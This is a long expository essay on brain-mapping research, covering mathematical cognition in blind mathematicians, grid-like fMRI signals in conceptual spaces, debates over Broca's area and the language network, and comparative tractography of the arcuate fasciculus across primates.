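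As a group, the blind mathematicians used much the same parietal and inferior temporal areas as the sighted ones, although the man with the lowest score had a weak response, mainly on the right. Advanced mathematics can therefore activate these areas in people who learned it without seeing it. A map made in sighted people would have predicted the blind group's active areas well.

The map would have missed the occipital cortex, though. This region at the back of the brain processes vision in sighted people, but mathematics also activated it in the blind men. The researchers suggest that this reflects either mental imagery or a new use for the visual cortex. In the two men who had once been able to see, parts of the occipital cortex were more active for statements they found easier to picture, which supports the imagery explanation. But the man who was born blind reported no mental images during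 the experiment, and parts of his occipital cortex responded too. His case points to a new use, although he was only one person and found the task difficult.

### Shared location and separate neurons

These scans don't show that mathematicians use number neurons to do topology. Recordings from animals show that different neurons in one area can handle different tasks that would look identical in a scan. *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics* reports evidence that the monkey's intraparietal sulcus contains separate populations of neurons for items shown all at once and items shown one after another. Researchers found neurons in the number area of the crow brain that respond to quantity in only one of these formats, mixed with neurons that respond in both.

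A scan of such an area could show complete overlap between the two number tasks, even though a decoder trained on one might fail on the other. Deciding whether a statement about compact groups is true differs from subtracting two from seven far more than dots in sequence differ from dots in a cluster, so it would not be surprising if different neurons handled the two kinds of mathematics.

The similar patterns of activity in the mathematicians are better evidence of reuse than overlap alone. Two unrelated sets of neurons would be unlikely to produce matching patterns across many voxels. But they might if they were intermixed in similar proportions, or if arithmetic and topology both need the same supporting operation, such as holding several items in memory. Even if the neurons are shared, they could take part in different computations. Amalric and Dehaene think higher mathematics is more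 likely to rest on a combination of numerical, ordinal, logical and spatial concepts than mainly on number.

### Grid cells and the sixfold signal

Research on navigation allows a more specific test, because some of the neurons involved fire in a pattern that is easy to recognize. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, an area on the inner side of the temporal lobe that supports navigation and memory. As a rat wanders around a box, a grid cell fires whenever the rat passes through any of several spots that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Each spot therefore has six neighbours, 60 degrees apart. Nearby grid cells have lattices with the same orientation and similar spacing, but the lattices are shifted relative to one another. Together, the cells' activity indicates where the rat is. Researchers have found grid cells in rodents, bats and monkeys, and have recorded similar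 activity in human neurosurgical patients.

An fMRI scan cannot show where a person is on the lattice, because each voxel averages over many cells whose lattices are shifted. But since the lattices share an orientation, the direction of movement might make a difference. The fMRI signal should be slightly stronger when a person moves along one of the lattice's axes than when they move between two axes. The axes repeat every 60 degrees, so the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction turns through a full circle. Researchers therefore look for a component of the signal proportional to

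cos(6(θ − φ)),

where θ is the direction of movement and φ is the orientation of the lattice.

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, looked for this signal while people moved through a two-dimensional space of birds, defined by neck length and leg length. A bird moves through this space as its shape changes, in a direction that depends on how fast its legs lengthen compared with its neck. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task. Participants first learned which bird shapes went with which Christmas symbols, so that the symbols marked locations in the space. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second and imagined it changing in the same way for four more. They then chose the symbol for the bird it would have become.

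Suppose θ is zero when only the neck grows and 90 degrees when only the legs grow, and a participant's φ is 15 degrees. If the legs and neck lengthen at the same rate, θ is 45 degrees. The formula gives cos(6 × 30°) = cos 180° = −1, so the signal should be weakest. If the legs lengthen almost four times as fast as the neck, θ is about 75 degrees. The formula then gives cos(6 × 60°) = cos 360° = 1, so the signal should be strongest.

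Researchers estimate φ from part of the data by fitting the signal to a weighted sum of sin 6θ and cos 6θ, because the two weights together determine φ. In the example, 6φ is 90 degrees, so all the weight would be on the sine. They then test whether the signal in the rest of the data follows cos(6(θ − φ)), using the estimated φ. As a control, they can look for patterns that repeat five or seven times in a circle, which grid cells should not produce.

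Constantinescu and her colleagues found the sixfold signal in the bird task, in much the same brain areas that show it when people navigate an ordinary space. It was consistent between sessions on the same day and between sessions more than a week apart. If grid cells produced it, people were using a navigation code for knowledge they had just acquired. That might not be a new function, since the code may always have been suited to anything that varies along two dimensions.

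### Replications and failures

Researchers have also found the signal in other abstract spaces. Zhang and colleagues found it in the entorhinal cortex while people moved through a space of artificial objects called Greebles (*Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*). In the neighbouring hippocampus, they found a pattern that repeats three times in a circle, and people's performance showed a similar pattern. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* reports the sixfold signal while people considered a choice, and *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports it while people searched a space of molecules. Electrical recordings, which don't depend on blood oxygen, have also revealed a grid-like code in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner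 surface of the frontal lobe, during choices between rewards of different sizes and probabilities.

*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* comes closest to testing an old decoder on new material. The researchers placed emotions in a two-dimensional space and showed people both written phrases and faces. They found the sixfold signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex but not in the entorhinal cortex. The φ estimated from phrases also predicted the response to faces, and the φ estimated from faces predicted the response to phrases. The effects were small, with differences in correlation of about 0.01. When the researchers defined the emotion space in another way, the faces no longer predicted the response to phrases.

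Some attempts to find the sixfold pattern have failed. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, as its title indicates, did not find it in a space of vowel sounds. Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals in a passive navigation human*, looked for the signal in 110 people who watched themselves move through a virtual room. They registered their hypotheses and methods before the analysis and found no reliable signal, even in younger people. Varying the data processing didn't consistently produce one either. Another team had recently failed to find the signal with the same task.

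Passive movement may explain these null results. The participants had no control over where they went, and passive transport disrupts grid cell firing in rodents. But the imagined-bird task involved no physical movement either, so this explanation works only if imagining a change counts as active. It might, since participants in that task had to continue the imagined movement themselves. Kransberg and colleagues also point out that papers on grid-like codes rarely emphasize null findings. This makes it hard to know how many other attempts have failed, or how much weight to give the number of positive reports.

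### What produces the signal

More basically, researchers do not know how grid cells would produce a sixfold fMRI signal. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* compares several explanations using simulations and calculations, and favours the one in which some grid cells also respond to head direction, with preferred directions that line up with the axes of the lattice. Another possibility is that cells respond less after repeated firing, which would happen more often on some paths than on others, but the data on individual cells are too sparse to settle this. The strength of the simulated signal also depended considerably on the path through the space.

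*Can grid cells produce hexadirectional signals?* disputes the favoured explanation. In recordings from rats, cells that combine grid and head-direction tuning did not produce a sixfold signal. The preprint argues that the standard analysis is insensitive to grid firing as such and can yield false positives. The amount of variation in firing did show a sixfold pattern in the rat data, which certain nonlinear transformations could turn into a measurable signal. Kerscher (2026), in *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry*, examined the shape of the individual spots in which grid cells fire, using 140 cells from one rat. The spots showed no more sixfold structure than circular ones would, so their shape is an unlikely source of the fMRI signal.

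The head-direction explanation is also harder to apply to the bird task, because people who lie in a scanner and imagine a bird with a longer neck aren't turning their heads. For the explanation to work, the brain would need something like a compass for concepts. *The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces* provides some evidence of one. When people compared word meanings, areas including parts of the medial parietal cortex responded less when a direction through the space of meanings was repeated, as expected if those areas represented that direction. It is unknown whether such a code could produce the entorhinal signal.

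The sixfold signal has appeared in too many tasks and laboratories to dismiss as a fluke, but the inference that grid cells produce it is much less secure. The bird experiment is reasonable evidence that conceptual and spatial tasks produce a similar pattern, but weaker evidence that the same neurons use the same code in both.

### What each map would let an observer read

Suppose an observer had mapped the number areas of an ancestral primate and then scanned a mathematician thinking about topology. The map would show roughly where to look, though it might not help the observer decode the activity there. The old decoder for quantities would be of little use, because most of the topology statements contain no quantities. With a few examples of each kind of thought, the observer could learn to tell mathematics from general knowledge. But because the four fields of mathematics produce almost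 the same activity, the observer would have trouble telling topology from algebra, let alone one theorem from another.

If the code really is shared, a map of grid cells would help in a different way. The observer would know what pattern to expect and could search for it anywhere, including in the prefrontal cortex, where they would not have looked based on a map of the entorhinal cortex. The signal would still be ambiguous, because it is the same for directions that differ by a multiple of 60 degrees, including opposite directions. In the worked example, it is just as strong when the bird's legs and neck shrink as when they grow in the same proportions. The observer also couldn't tell from the signal where in the space the person is.

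The most serious limitation is that the observer has to know θ to use the formula, which means already knowing that the person is thinking about birds, that necks and legs are the features that matter, and how both are changing. The method can therefore only test a guess about what someone is thinking. The value of φ can also become outdated. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people adapted quickly when the researchers rotated the layout of a task, but a grid-like code in the parietal cortex rotated more slowly, so for a while it did not match what people were doing.

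Electrodes would remove some of these limits. The decoder that Seidler and colleagues used on monkeys could indicate how many movements a monkey intended to make, including in some cases where that number was wrong. Recordings from many grid cells at once could reveal position as well as direction. An observer with such recordings might follow a train of thought across a mental map, but would still need other information to tell whether the map was of a room, a set of birds or a range of emotions.

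## Whether Broca's area is shared or divided among functions

In Soares's story, the imager gets lost when the lineage develops an internal language, so the brain areas behind language matter more here than those behind reading or arithmetic. The best known language area is Broca's area, in the lower part of the left frontal lobe. In the 1860s the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who could say only the syllable "tan", although he could make other sounds and move his mouth. After the patient died, Broca found damage in this part of his brain.

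Broca's area later became the leading example of neural reuse, because researchers kept finding activity there during tasks that involve no language. Anderson lists preparing a movement, putting actions in order, imagining human motion, recognizing and imitating other people's actions, and perceiving music. He cites a suggestion that language used the area when it emerged because the area already had sensorimotor functions that language needed. Music might have come later and used features that the area acquired by supporting language. In either case, the same tissue now serves both language and something else. The rival view is that "Broca's area" is one name for several small areas packed closely together, each with its own function.

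### Anderson's survey of imaging experiments

To find out how common such sharing is, Anderson used a database of published fMRI experiments, each comparing a task with a control task in healthy adults. He kept 1,469 experiments that fell into exactly one of 11 domains: carrying out actions, inhibiting actions, observing actions, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning.

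He then divided the cortex into regions and, for each region, counted the domains in which at least one experiment had reported activity there. With 66 large regions, the average region was active in 9.09 of the 11 domains. A large region could contain many separate areas, so he repeated the count with 998 small regions. Of the 968 that were active in any experiment, 92 percent were active in at least two domains, and the average was 4.32 domains.

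The average fell by more than half when the regions shrank. Some of that drop would be expected if the large regions contained neighbouring areas with different functions, but a small region also contains fewer activations, which by itself lowers the count. Even the small regions are too coarse to settle the question. They averaged about 11 activations each, from a total of 10,701, and a single stray activation was enough to add a domain. An activation could be up to 13 millimetres from the centre of the region to which Anderson assigned it.

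Anderson also predicted that older regions would take part in more functions. Researchers disagree about which regions are older, so he assumed that the back of the brain is older than the front, which he calls an oversimplification. Regions farther back were active in more tasks (r = −0.41) and in more domains (r = −0.31), so position accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in tasks and 10 percent in domains. Anderson acknowledges that the effect is modest, but it is the opposite of what traditional accounts would predict, on which the visual areas at the back are the most specialized. However, the result depends on his assumption about age, and imperfect control tasks could also inflate the counts at the back, because so many experiments use visual stimuli.

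His remaining prediction was that recently evolved functions would use more widely scattered regions. In a comparison of eight domains, language was the most scattered, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. The difference from language was significant only for the last three. The scatter fits his theory, but it could also arise if a typical language experiment engages several distinct networks at once, such as one for understanding sentences and another for handling difficult tasks.

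### How a localizer finds language areas in one person

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, favour this second explanation. They attribute much of the apparent overlap to averaging across people, whose brain areas differ in position, size and shape. Suppose researchers fit everyone's scans to a common template, and one point on it falls in a language area in six of ten people and in an area for demanding tasks in the other four. The average would show a response to both sentences and arithmetic at that point, even though nobody in the group has tissue there that responds to both. The same blurring probably affects Anderson's survey, since most early fMRI studies of language used group averages.

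A functional localizer is a short scan that avoids the problem by finding an area in each person based on what the area responds to. For language, the person spends a few minutes reading sentences, such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", and lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both require looking at letters and turning them into sounds, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The researchers subtract the response to non-words from the response to sentences in every voxel.

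The researchers next look within a few broad zones where most people show this difference. One map of such responses combines scans of 806 people. The zones only narrow the search, and the voxels selected within them differ from person to person. The researchers then measure how those voxels respond to other things, such as music or arithmetic. They estimate the response to language from separate data, so that a chance fluctuation that helped a voxel get selected doesn't also affect the estimate. They average across people only after these steps, using the strength of the response in each person's own language areas.

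The method picks out much the same areas with other materials, such as ordinary speech compared with the same speech played backwards, or a familiar language compared with an unfamiliar one. The areas are also stable over time, and two people scanned again after about two and five years had nearly the same maps as before.

### A language network beside the multiple-demand network

With this method, Fedorenko and her colleagues find a network of frontal and temporal areas that responds at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else they have tested. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. It shows little or no response to music, arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code, memory tasks, faces, gestures or other people's actions. Anderson cited a 2009 paper by Fedorenko as a sign that language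 and music have a similar structure, but these later results suggest that the brain processes them in different places despite this similarity.

The multiple-demand network lies close by in the frontal lobe. It responds to many difficult tasks but barely responds when people simply read or listen to sentences. Even difficult grammar increases activity only in the language network. The multiple-demand network does respond to calculation, whether the problem is written as "601 – 3 + 2" or in words. People with brain damage mainly in the language areas lose language but can still do mathematics, reason and work out what other people are thinking. Damage to the multiple-demand network impairs planning and reasoning but can leave language intact.

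Researchers who ignored these borders when scanning Broca's area would therefore find activity in many tasks. Some of that activity would reflect reuse, because the multiple-demand network serves many kinds of task. But the reused tissue would be this neighbouring network, not the tissue that handles sentences.

A third area nearby plans the movements of speech. Fedorenko and colleagues use the name "Broca's area" only for this one, since it is probably what Broca's patient had lost. It responds about as strongly to meaningless syllables as to sentences, and more to speech than to other mouth movements. Nina Dronkers cast doubt on its role when she compared stroke patients who had trouble articulating words and found that the only damage they all shared was in the insula, a fold of cortex deeper inside. But Argye Hillis and her colleagues pointed out that such strokes often damage the insula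 anyway. When they compared patients with and without insula damage, they found that articulation problems went with damage to Broca's area instead.

### The dispute over the localizer

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the localizer circular. They argue that researchers define the language network by its response to language and then test whether those same regions are selective for language. This criticism is only partly right, because a voxel that responds more to sentences than to non-words could respond just as strongly to music or arithmetic, so regions could fail the later tests. An area in the angular gyrus, a fold in the parietal lobe, did fail them. It responds more to sentences than to non-words, but it also responds strongly to meaningful things other than language. Fedorenko and colleagues originally counted it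 as part of the network and have since removed it. This shows that the tests can rule regions out, but it also partly supports the criticism, because a network will tend to look selective if researchers drop the regions that turn out not to be.

Better evidence against circularity comes from finding the network without the localizer. According to Stanford's *Potential language-specific brain network identified*, Cory Shain and Fedorenko analysed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people and grouped together the parts of each brain whose activity rose and fell at the same times. One of the resulting networks lay in the expected frontal and temporal areas and responded strongly to language and little else. When they discarded all the data from language tasks, they still found a very similar network in each person.

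In their letter, Drijvers and her colleagues object to a different kind of averaging from the one Fedorenko's team avoids. They argue that the language network appears only because researchers average over tens of thousands of voxels and many kinds of sentence, and that activity spreads across the whole brain when researchers look at particular grammatical forms separately. On this view, the supposed language areas are hubs that are often active because of their connections, and they coordinate different regions in different contexts. As a challenge, Drijvers and her colleagues ask whether the language network would still understand text if someone removed it from the brain, put it in a vat and fed it sentences.

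Fedorenko (2025), in posts that summarize her team's reply, answers that the areas contain tens of voxels, not tens of thousands. She shows a single voxel that consistently responded strongly to 500 different sentences. She agrees that many parts of the brain respond to language and that many also represent meaning, but says the voxels in the language network differ because they respond only to linguistic input. The vat is less of a challenge than it seems, because her team's review already implies that the isolated network could not follow a story. The language areas respond as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, and other networks have to link the sentences together.

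Fedorenko's laboratory has since found that language is more widely distributed in the brain than its earlier maps suggested. According to the McGovern Institute's *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought*, Agata Wolna and her colleagues reanalyzed localizer scans from 772 people using a more lenient statistical threshold. They found 17 further regions that respond to language, including parts of the hippocampus and of the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. These make up about 5 percent of the brain's volume. Some respond only to language, but three in the cerebellum also respond to other tasks. Fedorenko recalls seeing such regions early in her career and meeting "a huge amount of resistance" when she tried to include them in her papers.

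The 17 regions give Drijvers and her colleagues some support, but they are far fewer than the whole brain working on language would involve. They are also weak evidence on whether Broca's area is shared, because language could involve dozens of regions even if its frontal areas did nothing else. Showing that Broca's area is shared would require locating the language areas in individual people and finding that they respond strongly to action or music, and the letter includes no such measurements.

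### What remains of Anderson's case

Anderson anticipated the argument from brain damage. He argues that damage to one spot can impair a single ability even in a system without separate modules, and that such cases are the exception, since even famous patients often had several problems. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that injuries rarely stop at the borders between areas, so we should expect mixed deficits whether or not the areas share functions. A patient who loses language but can still do mathematics is therefore much more informative than one who loses both. This seems right, but these cases show only that people can do mathematics without the language areas, which could still be partly shared in healthy people. For example, thinking about what pictures mean produces some activity in the language areas, yet people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still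 judge what pictures mean.

Anderson could also appeal to the distinction between a region's working and its uses. Perhaps the language areas perform an operation that would suit other tasks, but only language currently uses it. This would keep the idea of a fixed working but would give up the prediction that made the theory interesting, that a typical region has many uses at once.

Anderson developed the theory further in a 2014 book, *After Phrenology*. In *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, a commentary on the book, Stanley and De Brigard (2016) argue that reuse does not rule out modules altogether. Methods from network science can identify specialized subsystems of cooperating regions that are consistent with reuse. A language network made of parts that also serve other functions would fit this version of the theory. A network in which even single voxels respond only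 to language is harder to fit, unless it counts as an exception. Anderson's survey allows for exceptions, since 79 of the 968 small regions were active in only one domain, but it would be odd for the theory's leading example to be one of them.

### Language and action in area 44

Researchers most often propose that language in Broca's area developed from action, a function that Friederici (2023) examines separately in *Evolutionary neuroanatomical expansion of Broca's region serving a human-specific function*. She focuses on Brodmann area 44, the rear part of Broca's area, defined by its cell structure, and argues that language and action occupy different parts of area 44.

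One of her two main sources is a meta-analysis of more than 416 experiments on action. Carrying out actions, imitating them and imagining them activated the back of area 44. Watching simple actions, preparing movements and learning them did not activate any part of Broca's area, although Anderson lists preparing movements and recognizing actions among its functions. Earlier meta-analyses had placed language at the front of area 44, and the language and action regions did not overlap. The front tended to be active with the temporal lobe and the back with the parietal lobe, which suggests that they belong to different networks.

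Friederici's other source is an experiment that compared using tools with understanding complex sentences. The two tasks activated separate spots in Broca's area, again with language in front, and overlapped only in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The experimenters took that overlap as a sign that language and tool use share resources and evolved together. Friederici doubts this because the basal ganglia also contribute to emotion and learning from rewards, so activity there is weak evidence of what two tasks have in common.

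The meta-analysis is not ideal evidence by Fedorenko's standards, because it compares different people in different studies. Separate peaks also do not rule out overlap at the edges of the active regions. Still, averaging across people tends to blur separate regions together, so it is unlikely to have produced the separation. Friederici lists testing language and action in the same people among the work still to be done.

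Friederici and Fedorenko agree that language and action are separate in Broca's area but disagree about what the language tissue does. Friederici holds that area 44 handles syntax, the rules for combining words, while the neighbouring area 45 handles meaning. Fedorenko and colleagues find that every language area responds to both word meanings and sentence structure. Each responds more to grammatical nonsense, such as "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves", than to a list of non-words, and most strongly to real sentences. Two leading groups can't agree on what this tissue computes even though they can scan living people, so it would be unreasonable to expect much more from a brain map made before language existed.

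### Why specialized tissue can still be old

None of this shows that evolution built the language network from scratch. A localizer shows what adult brain tissue responds to, and an area's history can be very different from its present use. The word area and the bones of the mammalian ear are both highly specialized but made from older parts. Exaptation or duplication with divergence could produce a selective language network from older parts too.

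Cortex that would normally serve another function can support language instead, at least early in life. When a young child suffers damage to the left hemisphere, a language network can develop in the right hemisphere with no noticeable effect on the child's language.

Friederici proposes that area 44 originated partly through reuse. When researchers aligned human and chimpanzee brains by their folds, they found that the human area extends farther forward and that the spot used for language lies in that extension. In her account, the area originally served action, and its expansion gave language a separate space. She calls this "partial neural reuse". It could equally well be described as the addition of new tissue next to old, since the tissue is of an old type but this part of it may never have served action. MPI CBS's *Core language network separated from other networks during primate evolution*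 (2024) describes Friederici and Yannick Becker's related argument that the core language network separated from other networks for communication as primates evolved.

The selectivity of language areas does count against a stronger claim, that people today understand and produce sentences with circuits they also use to plan or recognize actions. If that were true, a person's language areas should respond to actions, but they hardly do. Speech is a partial exception because speaking is itself an action, but the area that plans it processes sounds regardless of their meaning.

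### What an ancestor's map would have got right

Suppose an observer had mapped the frontal cortex of an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. If living primates are a fair guide, the map would have labelled something like area 44 as an area for action. In humans, that label would still be roughly correct for the back of the area but wrong for the front, which now handles language. If Friederici is right about the expansion, much of the front would not have been on the map.

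Some of the map's older entries would also have become outdated. Watching someone grasp an object produces relatively more frontal activity in monkeys and more parietal activity in humans. In another comparison, simple rule-based sequences activated a counterpart of Broca's area in monkeys but not in human adults, who used only the neighbouring frontal operculum. An observer who used the map to find where humans process simple sequences would have looked partly in the wrong place, even though the task was not new. Entries for the older vocal system would probably have stayed more accurate. Hage and Nieder, in *Dual Neural Network Model for the Evolution of Speech and Language*, propose that a conserved network produces the inborn calls of other primates and the non-verbal sounds of humans, and that a frontal network for voluntary control joined it during primate evolution.

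The map is most likely to be right about a code for controlling the mouth. Anderson describes experiments in which Michael Graziano and his colleagues electrically stimulated the part of a monkey's motor cortex that controls the face. Stimulation at one site opened the mouth about two centimetres and moved the tongue to a particular position, wherever the tongue and jaw had started. The tissue seemed to specify a final posture rather than contractions of single muscles. Speakers likewise produce each phoneme, a basic sound of speech, by moving the vocal tract toward a certain posture. Graziano and his colleagues suggest that the monkey's system for eating could be a precursor of this, and Anderson adds that a motor system organized around simple contractions might have led to something more like Morse code.

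If they are right, an observer who knew the old posture code could have worked out more easily which sounds a person was producing. The code might also have helped with some inner speech, since people who silently repeat a phone number to themselves activate areas for speech production. But the observer would have had something like a phonetic transcript in an unknown language. The map would have contained no words or grammar, and a decoder for hand actions attached to the back of area 44 might have kept identifying actions without any sign that the tissue in front of it was processing sentences.

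Soares's imager wants to know what the animal is thinking. An observer with that goal would lose less by being unable to decode sentences than one who wanted to read language. People with severe aphasia can still solve logic problems and infer what others believe, so much of human reasoning must take place outside the language network. The observer might still be able to follow some of it in other networks.

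## Wiring for speech and language in humans, apes and monkeys

In humans, the language tissue at the front of area 44 works with areas in the temporal lobe through connecting fibres. If this connection evolved later than the areas themselves, an observer who had mapped only the areas in an ancestor would have learned little about language. From 2008 until recently, most researchers thought that an important part of the connection existed only in humans.

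The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe, curving around the back of the Sylvian fissure (the deep groove above the temporal lobe). Its upper branch ends in the superior temporal gyrus, the top ridge of the temporal lobe, and its lower branch ends in the middle temporal gyrus just beneath. Researchers associate the upper branch with repeating speech and the lower branch with word meaning and grammar. The lower branch seemed to be uniquely human.

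### How researchers trace nerve fibres

Diffusion MRI measures how water moves in the brain. Water spreads more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so the scan indicates which way the fibres run in each voxel. A tractography program then draws lines, called streamlines, that follow these directions from voxel to voxel. A deterministic program follows the most likely direction at every step. A probabilistic program draws thousands of lines from each starting point, varies their directions slightly, and counts how many reach the target. This count is only loosely related to the number of fibres. Researchers choose where the lines start, which regions they must cross and which they must avoid, and these choices affect the result.

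Tractography can draw connections that don't exist, for example by following the wrong bundle where two cross, and it can miss real ones. *Bridging Histology and Tractography* compared its results in the human prefrontal cortex with what anatomists know from monkeys and found both kinds of error. Tractography also can't show which way signals travel, and *The Brain/MINDS Marmoset Connectivity Resource* notes that it has trouble tracing paths through the tangled fibres just under the cortex, which makes the ends of a bundle especially uncertain. *Ex vivo diffusion MRI of the human brain* describes a test on the crossing of the optic nerves, where anatomists know the correct paths. The program made more errors as the image resolution fell toward what scanners achieve in living people.

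Tracers are more direct. Researchers inject a dye or virus into a living animal's brain, neurons carry it along their fibres, and the researchers later kill the animal and examine the tissue. *Comparison between diffusion MRI tractography and histological tract-tracing of cortico-cortical structural connectivity* notes that tracers can leak from the injection site or spread passively. An injection also shows only the fibres that begin or end at its site. More importantly, scientists cannot use tracers on people and do not use them on chimpanzees, so the comparison between humans and their closest relatives depends on diffusion MRI.

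### The case for a branch found only in humans

The idea that the lower branch is unique to humans comes from a 2008 comparison of humans, chimpanzees and macaques by James Rilling and his colleagues. They reported that the human tract extends further into the temporal lobe. According to *Connectivity and the search for specializations in the language-capable brain*, this finding later guided both computational and clinical accounts of language.

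Uneven expansion of the human cortex does not by itself explain why the arcuate fasciculus reaches the middle temporal gyrus in humans but not in macaques. Expansion could have moved an area from the top of the temporal lobe to a lower position, so that fibres ending in the same area would seem to have a new target. Eichert, Verhagen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *What is special about the human arcuate fasciculus?* with scans of 25 humans and five macaques. They used 23 landmarks to stretch the macaque cortex into the shape of the human one. An area near the end of the macaque tract did shift downward, but the tract's endings still did not reach the middle temporal gyrus.

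Chimpanzees are a better comparison than macaques. Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, compared 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques. For every point on the cortex, they estimated how strongly it connects with each of 18 tracts that all three species have. This gives each point a profile, which they could compare with profiles from anywhere in another species' brain. Researchers usually measure the mismatch between two profiles with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose symmetric form is

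Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of tract i in the two profiles. Identical profiles give zero. If a human point gets 80 percent of its connections from the arcuate fasciculus and 20 percent from one other tract, and a macaque point has the reverse, the result is 0.6 log 4 + 0.6 log 4, or about 1.7 with natural logarithms. A human point is distinctive if even its best match in the other species has a high score.

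The human middle temporal gyrus stood out for its arcuate connections, which its best matches in chimpanzees and macaques lacked. In the lower frontal lobe, the best matches in chimpanzees had some arcuate connections, but those in macaques had none. Bryant and her colleagues suggest that the arcuate tract grew first at its frontal end, in the ape lineage, and then at its temporal end, in the human lineage.

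### A weak lower branch in chimpanzees

Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, reported that chimpanzees have the lower branch after all. They scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos. Because a dead brain doesn't move, each scan could last about 90 hours, and the voxels were only half a millimetre across. Tracing the tract by hand with a deterministic program, they found the lower branch in 9 of 39 hemispheres, from eight animals. A probabilistic program found it in all 20 animals.

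In the chimpanzees' left hemisphere, the upper branch was typically 14.3 times as strong as the lower one. In 20 humans, the lower branch was 6.3 times as strong as the upper one. Relative to the upper branch, the human lower branch is therefore about 90 times as strong as the chimpanzee one (14.3 × 6.3). The right hemisphere showed a similar reversal, with ratios of 45.3 in chimpanzees and 2.5 in humans. These ratios are rough because they are based on streamline counts and because the humans, unlike the chimpanzees, were scanned alive and at lower resolution, but only a very large error could produce a reversal of this size.

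The chimpanzee branch is less certain. The 2008 comparison described it in one of four chimpanzees, and later analyses of chimpanzees from the same database did not find it. Chauvel, Uszynski and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture*, also found no clear lower branch in scans of 39 living chimpanzees. Their voxels had about 55 times the volume of those in the post-mortem scans, so they could easily have missed a thin bundle. They acknowledge that the tract's shape in chimpanzees is disputed and depends heavily on the method.

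A more sensitive method can also find more false connections. Becker and colleagues guarded against this by excluding the fold between the two gyri, where lines might stray from one branch to the other, and by repeating the analysis with a deterministic program, which gave the same pattern. The branch probably exists, but nobody can check it directly without tracers.

Experience may also affect the tract. The lower branch was stronger on the left, as it is in most people, in eight of nine zoo chimpanzees but only two of six wild ones. Earlier work had found that training chimpanzees to imitate people shifts related connections toward the left. The zoo and wild groups were too small for a statistical test, but if the difference is real, part of the human pattern might come from using the tract.

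Becker and his colleagues conclude that evolution strengthened an existing connection. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* (Zhang, Song and Tan, 2026) cites the same ratios as a sign of "qualitative reorganization". The disagreement is partly about words, because a connection that goes from marginal to dominant can change what a network does without any new wiring. The abstract of a February talk, CARTA's *Human brain specializations related to language and theory of mind* (2026), still takes the older view, listing both the size and the course of the human tract as specializations. The evidence for a difference in size is strong, but the difference in course may be only one of degree.

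### Macaque neurons and marmoset tracts

In monkeys, researchers can check the scans against tracers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus*, injected viruses into the lower frontal cortex of four macaques to make neurons there fluoresce. They then imaged the brains in enough detail to follow individual fibres, and reconstructed 24 neurons in two of the macaques. The neurons that took the arcuate route curved around the end of the Sylvian fissure and ended in or near the auditory cortex, at the back of the upper temporal lobe. One set of older tracer experiments found no arcuate fibres to the macaque counterparts of Broca's area, but some of these arcuate neurons came from the edge of that region.

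None of the arcuate neurons reached the lower temporal lobe. The team followed only a few of them, so it could have missed rare fibres, but diffusion scans of macaques also show that the tract stops higher up.

The same experiment tested how closely diffusion MRI matches traced neurons. Huang and colleagues divided the volume shared by the traced neurons and the diffusion reconstruction by the smaller of the two volumes, so 1 would mean complete overlap. The overlap averaged 0.42, with 0.58 at the temporal end and only 0.14 at the frontal end, where the fibres fan out. These figures overstate the accuracy of diffusion MRI alone, because the researchers used the traced neurons to guide the reconstruction. Diffusion MRI is more reliable at the temporal end, which is the part in dispute in chimpanzees. Claims about changes at the frontal end need more caution, including Bryant's suggestion that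 it grew first and Huang's finding that human and macaque connections differ more in the frontal lobe than in the temporal lobe.

Findings in marmosets, small and very vocal South American monkeys, further complicate the account of frontal connections. The marmoset lineage separated from the human one about 35 million years ago, before the macaque lineage did. In *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that a tracer injected into one marmoset's area 45, the front part of Broca's area in humans, revealed a pathway running above the insula to the auditory cortex and the area next to it. Other injections and diffusion scans confirmed the connection, including a scan of a single brain with voxels 0.08 millimetres across.

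Wang and her colleagues then compared 24 living marmosets with 40 humans, 46 chimpanzees and eight macaques. The tract reached the middle temporal gyrus only in humans. Most of the chimpanzee scans were again coarse, but the team also reconstructed the tract in one chimpanzee brain at half-millimetre resolution and did not report a lower branch. This is some evidence against Becker's finding, although Becker also failed to find the branch by hand tracing in 12 of 20 animals.

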